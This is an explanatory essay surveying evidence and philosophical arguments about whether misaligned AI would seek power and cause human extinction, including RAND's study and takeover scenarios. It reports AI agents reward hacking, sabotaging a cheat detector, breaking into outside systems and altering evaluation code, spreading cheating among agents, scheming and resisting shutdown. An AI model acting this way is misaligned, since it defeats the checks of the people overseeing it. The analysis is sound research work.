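Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that narrow training had broad effects that few people would have predicted. The security-class result fits the Mechanize view better, since it suggests that the model had learned to act like a certain kind of person and that developers can influence which kind. The malice spread across many subjects, as a stable goal would, but the experiment did not show the model working towards any particular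 end.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) found that reward-seeking can spread in the same way. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, its other behaviour got worse. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of trials. Researchers largely prevented the spread to other behaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, although it still cheated.

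Other evidence suggests that companies can reduce reward-seeking by changing what they reward. According to S.K., an investigation in August 2025 found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 encouraged users' delusions less than any other model tested. Its developers had relied on tasks with checkable answers and on self-criticism instead of training it to please people. On a separate test of flattery, Kimi was sycophantic less than half as often as the next best model, although it graded its own answers. If the result holds up, flattery came from a bad training signal, and developers got roughly what they trained for.

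Some models also let concern for others distort their work. A book review in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time when researchers told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3 per cent of the time when a positive grade would. The reviewer, who had criticised the book for never establishing that AIs would want things, saw this as a sign that they might be starting to. The models put an unassigned aim ahead of their task, which is what a foreign goal would look like, but the aim was compassionate and one that most people would recognise.

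### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers. OpenAI later reported, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, that on 19 July five agents had also got into its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

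This is the clearest large case of reward-seeking outside an experiment. Critics of the book can say that the agents wanted a good score, as training had taught them to, and showed no interest in ruling anyone. Defenders can say that nobody at OpenAI intended that goal, yet hundreds of agents crossed several barriers to pursue it. Both are correct, but step 3 requires only that the agents had an unintended goal, and they did. Step 4 covers whether goals like this lead to a bid for lasting power.

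Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

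On that account, the models were trying to do what people had asked. An AI with a secret plan would have had reason to hide what it was doing, so the lack of concealment is evidence against the models having a stable goal of their own. However, the company was assessing its own products. Even if its account is right, a more capable system that dismissed signs that its victims were real could do enormous damage, whatever its ultimate goal.

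Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

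Reward-seeking explains only part of this. If agents copied a cheat because it earned reward, they should have stopped when it was rejected, but rejection did little to prevent the copying. The habit also carried over to new tasks. The agents seem to have picked up a sense of what was normal in the group, as people do, which favours the Mechanize view that AI faults are human ones. But the finding complicates the hope that trustworthy AIs will align their successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* asks whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. Nothing in Vaid's experiments suggests that they would, but developers who had tested each copy alone could badly misjudge how honestly the thousand would work together.

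## Philosophers on whether misaligned goals lead to seizing power

Step 4 of the extinction argument is that unintended goals would lead a superintelligence to seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any goal. This is a much stronger claim than that AI can have unintended goals, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Several philosophers agree that power is useful but deny that step 4 follows.

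### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

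Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence when he states instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks this is too quick, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is even harder to establish. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

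Thorstad's argument requires only that an agent could want power but want other things more, so it doesn't depend on the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. Thorstad criticizes Carlsmith's argument, which ends with disempowerment, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends just as much on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

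The usual informal defence of that claim is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. It has two premises:

1. People will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

The argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is valid only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in a weak sense, because it would have a goal its developers did not want. In this sense the first premise is very plausible, but the second is not, because such a mild preference would give an AI little reason to seize power.

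Thorstad offers two stronger senses of misalignment that might support the second premise. In catastrophic underweighting, an AI regards some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, an AI values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of progress toward it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity.

He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence must cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to test drugs. To see how each kind of misalignment could lead to this outcome, suppose the AI could find a cure in ten years by ordinary research, or in one year by taking control of humanity and experimenting on everyone. The table uses invented values for the nine years saved and for the loss of human power.

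| The AI's values | Each year saved | Human disempowerment | Total for taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 10 | −1,000,000 | −999,910 |
| Weakly misaligned | 11 | −1,000,000 | −999,901 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 10 | −50 | +40 |
| Rapid swamping | 200,000 | −1,000,000 | +800,000 |

The weakly misaligned AI values a cure slightly too much, but it prefers not to take control almost as strongly as the well-aligned AI does. The underweighting AI values medical progress sensibly but cares very little about human freedom. The swamping AI considers disempowering humans as bad as we do, but takes control anyway because it values speed so much more.

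Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals and that developers may not notice. One AI that had to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems, and neither error comes close to a willingness to disempower humanity. Language models understand what people mean much better. Thorstad tested GPT-4o on Russell's example, in which an AI gives people tumours. The model refused to do this and replied that it would aim to save lives and end suffering.

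That answer is good evidence of what GPT-4o understood, but weaker evidence of how it would act. Betley and colleagues' experiment on the same model and Anthropic's blackmail tests give reason to doubt that an AI will always act on the morality it can recite. But neither experiment showed an AI prepared to disempower humanity to achieve a goal. Thorstad has found a real gap in the argument. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to fill it, and he has not shown that no other argument could.

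### Grace's doubts about goals and values

Katja Grace raised related doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She presented them as gaps in the argument and thought others could probably fill some of them.

One argument concerns how strongly an AI would pursue its goals. A perfect maximiser always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure, so it has a reason to control anything that might affect the score. But no physical system can do all the calculations this requires. Grace calls real systems pseudo-agents and places them on a rough scale, with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at the right temperature.

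A useful AI might be much less goal-directed than a maximiser. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for new ways to tidy it. An AI working for Walmart might plan and forecast to raise profits, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains with nanotechnology. If maximisers are hard to use safely, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed AIs, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects companies to build AIs that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

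The 2026 incidents are evidence against the most reassuring version of this account. OpenAI's agents got around barriers nobody meant them to cross, which the tidying robot could not do. But they were still far from trying to control everything that might affect their scores. Grace is right that people who make the argument rarely specify how far along the scale an AI must be before it becomes deadly.

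Grace's other main doubt is whether small errors in an AI's values would be fatal. People disagree with one another even after careful thought, so human values span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might rule no worse than another human. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, since leaving out boredom, for instance, might make the ideal future one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could also call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. People can leave out a whole component when they write down their values from memory, but learning from many examples tends to produce smaller errors.

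The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a picture of a face can't pretend, but Grace concedes that an AI might only pretend to share our values during training, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Second, a superintelligence would search for whatever its values ranked highest, and a small error in those values can matter a great deal in such a search, as it does for Alexander's cake-making AI.

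### Mathematical arguments about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that AIs will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and consider which moves are best for an agent when those rewards are shuffled among the states. Roughly, a move that keeps more futures open is best under at least as many shufflings as a move that keeps fewer open. Shutdown leaves only one future. If an agent must settle in one of ten states, each with a different reward, and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown is best in only a tenth of the shufflings.

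Thorstad first objects that wanting to avoid shutdown is different from wanting to disempower people. An AI that wanted to save whales would also have a reason to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, but their theorem doesn't prove this. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, points out that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The theorem would support step 4 if an AI could avoid shutdown only by overpowering humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe this, but it needs a separate argument.

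Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem favours going there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a clever AI would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it implies that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

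Finally, Thorstad objects to the shuffling itself. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, robbing her −100, blackmailing her −150 and murdering her −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle those numbers would make a crime his favourite option. But his upbringing did not assign the values at random, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Belrose and Pope made the same complaint about counting possible goals in step 3. The theorem's relevance to real AIs therefore depends on how training shapes their goals.

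*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether arguments that AIs would resist shutdown support a claim strong enough to imply existential risk. It also raises the practical concern that some technical remedies carry a high "safety tax", or loss of usefulness.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side. They think sceptics should have to explain how humanity will survive, and they describe four main ways it could:

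- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. The obstacles are rapid progress, the possibility that AI will improve itself, and the danger that millions of merely human-level AIs might be enough to threaten us.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. People would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same.
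- Alignment: powerful AIs don't want to destroy us. But companies will train them to serve some people against others, and they may compete with humans for resources and control. Developers would also have little use for an AI that simply ignored us, so they would keep building others.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and AI may at times become more dangerous faster than safety methods improve.

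Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes oversight look especially weak. For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 86 per cent over 2,000 years if it never falls. They count humanity as destroyed if everyone dies, if the population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices, so their result is not an estimate of extinction alone.

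They also conclude that if a safety system prevents an AI from destroying a city, it may prevent the public alarm that would have led to a ban, and a stronger AI may later destroy everyone. They do not recommend causing or allowing accidents, but if one happens, they want people to be ready to use it to win support for a ban.

If each way of surviving has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent if each chance is 10 per cent, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each is 90 per cent. Like Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, the total depends on whether the forecaster has properly allowed for the earlier failures. In their response to critics, they accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that the method gives only an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way they have not listed, such as aligned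 AIs restraining misaligned ones. They doubt that such omissions make the estimate much too high.

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they have not shown why conflict between AIs and humans would end in destruction. Nation-states also make long-term plans, favour some people over others and come into conflict. To argue that nation-states will destroy humanity, one would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Wanting power also doesn't imply wanting as much as possible. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him, given everything he cares about.

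Svarc concludes that the argument needs a much stronger premise: for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best way to achieve all its goals, even if this destroys humanity. This is very close to the claim Thorstad says nobody has established. Svarc also finds some of the evidence against current alignment methods too weak to support the argument. In one example of a goal that generalised wrongly, a model only asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

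Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with both general points, but answer that states deter one another because they have comparable strength, whereas humans may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. People might also give AIs more reason to seek power by treating them badly: constantly replacing them, taking the products of their work and frustrating their goals. They cite newer experiments in which leading models schemed or pretended to be aligned. But they say these arguments need only take a few percentage points off the probability of alignment. A reduction that small may be enough to challenge someone who is almost sure alignment will succeed, but it gives very little support to someone who is almost sure it will fail.

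### When taking power is cheap

The best answer to Thorstad and Svarc is that an AI that could take power easily might not need an extreme love of power, or very bad goals, to seize it. Christian Tarsney (2025) gives this idea a mathematical basis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in response to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a 2024 forerunner of Thorstad's paper.

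Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and the range of probabilities it could give them. He proves that on several versions of this definition, agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more power. But no definition that predicts their choices this way can rank every pair of options.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, leaving the others at one-sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, because it can be certain of avoiding the outcome it hates. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is one-half instead of one-third. We can't say which option an agent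 will choose without knowing something about its goals.

This uncertainty largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises its expected success, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or seeking it would require large sacrifices. When an agent has many strong rivals and trying to gain power is risky, the theory predicts much less about what it will do.

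A simple calculation shows why the cost matters for an AI with only mildly wrong goals. Such an AI wants a future close to the one people would create anyway, so it has little to gain from taking over. Suppose the gain is worth 10 to it, and failure would cost it 100 because people would retrain it. With a 50 per cent chance of success, it should expect to lose 45 by trying:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

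With a 99 per cent chance, it should expect to gain 8.9:

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith argues that whether an AI seeks power depends on its overall incentives, including how much time it has. An AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer.

But the calculation leaves out any objection the AI has to disempowering people. If it counted disempowerment as a harm of 10 or more, it would refuse even when success was certain. Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is an objection of this kind, and it would remain even if the robbery were easier. An AI with mildly wrong goals would therefore take power only if the error in its goals weakened this objection. For example, it might care about people's health almost exactly as we do but care too little about whether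 they govern themselves. That is a more believable fault than a willingness to give everyone cancer. It would also make extinction less likely, since an AI that took power for the sake of people's health would want them alive.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals, and he isn't sure how hard alignment will be. He also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it, though the other often will lose power when they want different things and neither will give way. But he points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The critics' objections count much more against near-certainty than against that level of concern.

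### Three popular objections

Many well-known critics of the extinction argument make their case in interviews and newspapers, where they rarely set out every premise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three of these arguments and find all three unconvincing. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the article in March 2026. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 call for a pause in AI development, so the group is not neutral.

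According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and focuses companies and politicians on future dangers. It therefore draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and violating privacy. Thorstad has made a version of this argument on his blog. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and they note that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes while vetoing a bill on catastrophic risks. They concede that some trade-offs are possible, since cleaning biased data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. The distraction argument is about what people should discuss, so even if it is correct, it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

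According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. Its defenders add that we already have good reasons to correct those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reject this last step, because people may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every danger involves a failing. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If a defender calls that a failing too, the argument becomes trivial, because one could then blame human frailty for any harm from any technology.

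The checkpoints argument comes largely from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They accept that a superintelligence could conceivably cause extinction but consider it very unlikely. AI depends on people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise this and preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people could stop at each major step towards one. People could also refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

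Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives would be of little use, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the decision not to build it more promising, but developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

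Their reply is reasonable if the AI is already determined to take power, but Thorstad disputes that premise. A list of things a superintelligence could do is no evidence that it would want to do them. The checkpoints may also affect whether an AI tries. While it needs people to keep its machines running, it would lose a great deal by destroying humanity, and by Tarsney's reasoning a large enough loss should deter most agents. But this protection is temporary, because each mine, factory and power station that can run without people reduces the loss, and a patient AI could encourage us to automate them.

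## The RAND study of whether AI could kill every human

A superintelligence that wanted people dead and no longer needed them to run its machines would still have to kill all of them, which is partly a physical problem. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of that problem called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

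The RAND study's lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He proposed it as a sceptic, because pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more real threats than AI. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, so their study does not address steps 1 to 4 of the extinction argument.

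The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The word "conclusively" sets a high bar. A scenario with a one in ten chance of killing everyone would alarm most people, but it would not refute the hypothesis. Failing to find a conclusive scenario also doesn't prove that none exists.

The researchers examined three dangers that people often regard as threats to human existence. The table gives their conclusions, taken from Vermeer's article and the passages of the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

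| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People live in too many places, and some would survive the fallout and the nuclear winter |
| Engineered pandemics | The team could not tell how likely this was, and could not rule it out | Some communities would cut themselves off |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to work on an enormous scale without other people noticing |

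The authors did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, because people would move to wherever was still habitable, even if that meant the poles. Extinction would require someone to deliberately release gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The authors call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that they don't know how AI would be instrumental in it. Their clearest route to extinction is therefore one that people might be able to take without AI.

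### Why killing most people is not enough

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require the deaths of about 99.99994 per cent of people.

The last survivors would also be much harder to reach than the average person, because most would live in remote places or would have isolated themselves once they saw the danger. An AI would have to keep hunting them after the power stations and data centres it ran on had lost their staff. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI had killed everyone.

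Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and collapse does not imply extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain separately why the survivors would fail to adapt. For instance, evidence that AI could help cause a terrible pandemic does not by itself support step 6.

The RAND team weakens this reassurance by conceding that an adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody. It also concedes that survivors of a collapse would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so humanity might die out later even if enough people survived at first to rebuild. For nearly everyone alive today, a catastrophe that spared 800,000 people would be no better than extinction, though it would make the claim that everyone will die false and leave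 open the possibility of later generations.

### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction in these ways unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
- the ability to survive and keep acting without humans to maintain it.

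Deception is the ability that today's systems show most clearly. Vermeer mentions that developers have already seen AI scheme, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception and self-preservation among the warning signs in advanced models.

The evidence on physical control is more mixed. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can enter computer systems they weren't meant to enter, but controlling a chemical plant is very different from entering a software repository. Robots could make physical control easier. RAND researchers who study robotics raise the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

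No AI today could survive without people. The objective of killing everyone may be the easiest requirement to meet, since a malicious person could give it to an AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

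Because an AI would need all four, governments can watch for each as a sign of danger. An economy that could run without people would be visible for years before it was complete, but an AI that was good at deception would try to hide both that skill and its objective. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI or a person.

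Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all, and he finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. He supports research on AI safety but opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

Vermeer's later work at RAND deals with AI that has already escaped control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses emergency measures as drastic as shutting down the global internet. He evidently thinks governments should prepare for a loss of control even if extinction would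 be very hard to bring about.

### Means nobody has thought of

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to inform the public about such dangers, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

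This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess program Stockfish. MIRI (2024) similarly defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humans in every strategically relevant activity, including science and war. By that definition, a superintelligence would be better than RAND at finding ways to kill people.

The objection has some historical support, since a team studying the same question in 1825 would have missed nuclear weapons. But the team might still have been right about extinction, because a weapon that nobody foresaw can fall well short of killing everyone. RAND's researchers concluded that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.

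The comparison with chess also assumes that a way to win exists. The rules of chess allow checkmate, and people have watched strong programs deliver it many thousands of times. Nobody knows whether physics and biology allow a reliable way to kill every human. A superintelligence is more likely than we are to find such a way, but only if there is one.

A commenter under the Observatory's article argued that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the study's critics should start by naming a strategy RAND had missed. This is a little unfair, because their objection is that people might be unable to name it. Anyone who thought of a workable plan would also have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of published plans is weaker evidence than it looks.

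No experiment could refute the claim that some unknown method exists, since a critic can always say that the right one is missing from the list. Scientists can test particular methods, however. For example, research could give us much more confidence about whether the self-copying nanotechnology that Yudkowsky fears is physically possible. If AI systems began to find weapons that experts had thought impossible, that would be a reason to take unknown methods more seriously. For now, the possibility of unknown methods is a good reason to put the risk higher than RAND's three scenarios alone would suggest. It doesn't justify near-certainty, because there may also be defences and physical limits that we don't know about.

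### Taking control first

The Observatory also objects that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. The Observatory calculates that the invaders needed to kill only about 0.01 per cent of the population to gain control. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period.

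This would remove much of the difficulty RAND found. People who would hide from a pandemic they could see coming might not hide from a ruler that seemed to have left them in peace. Such an AI could also build its own industry before it acted, so the death of its human workers would no longer shut it down.

One commenter complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the standard for judging the study, because RAND had deliberately limited it to techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but the limit also means that its conclusion can't be used as an estimate of the total risk of extinction.

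The example of the Netherlands supports step 5 better than step 6. It shows how easily an invader can gain control of a country, but most of the Dutch survived the occupation. The Observatory says only that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", and whether an AI would have that goal is a separate dispute. The Observatory also concedes that the argument is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

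### Extinction without an attack

RAND's researchers concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes a warning from MIRI that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity "as a side-effect of other operations". The two claims are compatible because RAND did not study a slow loss of the land, food and clean air that people need.

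Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, include this possibility in a wider classification, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each category with a story.

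| Who intends to kill | Story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy takes over the land that people need for farming | Most of the people who are left |
| States | Automated armies escalate border clashes into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments | Most people |
| Individuals | Small groups use AI to plan the destruction of humanity | Most people or everyone |
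| AI | AI systems take power, keep the survivors content, then turn all living things into raw material | Everyone |

Critch and Tsimerman argue that these five categories cover every case, so humanity has to avoid all of them. Only the last requires an AI that itself intends to kill, and its story is the only one that clearly ends in extinction. Most of their stories end with some people possibly still alive, so RAND's question about the survivors applies to those stories too.

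In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots become common and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries give them legal rights. Robots soon produce and buy most of the world's goods, and they outnumber human voters. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines become more profitable than farms. Food runs short, and pollution that does not harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to change anything. Within a few years of farming's collapse, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects.

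This route avoids two of RAND's four requirements, because nobody needs to aim for extinction or hide a plan. The machines still need to control the physical economy and run it without human help. They also kill people who resist violently, so the story involves more deliberate harm than its category suggests.

A slow process could reach survivors whom a sudden attack might miss. After a war or pandemic, the remaining people might find empty land and start again. If a machine economy kept expanding, it would eventually reach that land too. But a slow process also gives people more time to stop it, so the story depends on their losing political power before they go hungry. The story moves from office software to robots as legal workers in about four years, and how fast AI could take over so much of the economy is disputed.

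Sienicki and Sienicki's method of dividing up the risk shows what RAND's findings leave out. Applied to extinction alone, it gives:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe) + P(extinction without such a catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe, and a 2 per cent chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.2 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a gradual route, the total is 1.2 per cent. RAND's evidence about survivors is a reason to lower the 2 per cent figure, but it has little bearing on the gradual route, which accounts for five-sixths of the total.

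People can test the gradual route better than the appeal to unknown means, because its early stages would be measurable. Economists could track how much of the economy runs without human labour and how much income still goes to people. Others could track whether governments still overrule the advice of AI systems and whether machines are displacing farms. If people kept their incomes and political influence as machines did more of the work, that would be early evidence against the gradual route. If both declined together, there would be cause for alarm long before food ran short. Nobody can test in advance the last stage, in which whoever controls the economy lets the remaining people starve even though feeding them would take only a small part of its land.

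## AI takeover that leaves people alive

Whether AIs that controlled the economy would let the last humans starve depends on how many resources it would take to feed them and how much the AIs cared about them. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt accept that misaligned AI may win control (step 5) and take that risk very seriously, but they reject the claim that everyone would then almost certainly die (step 6). They think keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even faint concern could save them.

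Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made his case in a long comment on a blog post by Soares. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made his in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

Christiano and Greenblatt largely accept Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them by using up what they need to live. Greenblatt thinks this would probably happen as a by-product of industrial growth. But both doubt that the AI would be completely indifferent.

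### What survival would cost

Greenblatt expects delay to be an AI's main loss from keeping people alive. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as it could might boil the oceans, so it would have to build more slowly for people to survive. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even a short delay would put some galaxies out of its reach, because the universe is expanding.

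By a rough calculation, an AI would lose very little by delaying. If the resources within its reach shrank steadily to nothing over 10 billion years, it would lose one part in 10 billion of them by waiting a year, and about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. Both figures fall within Christiano's range of one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of what they have on things like preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

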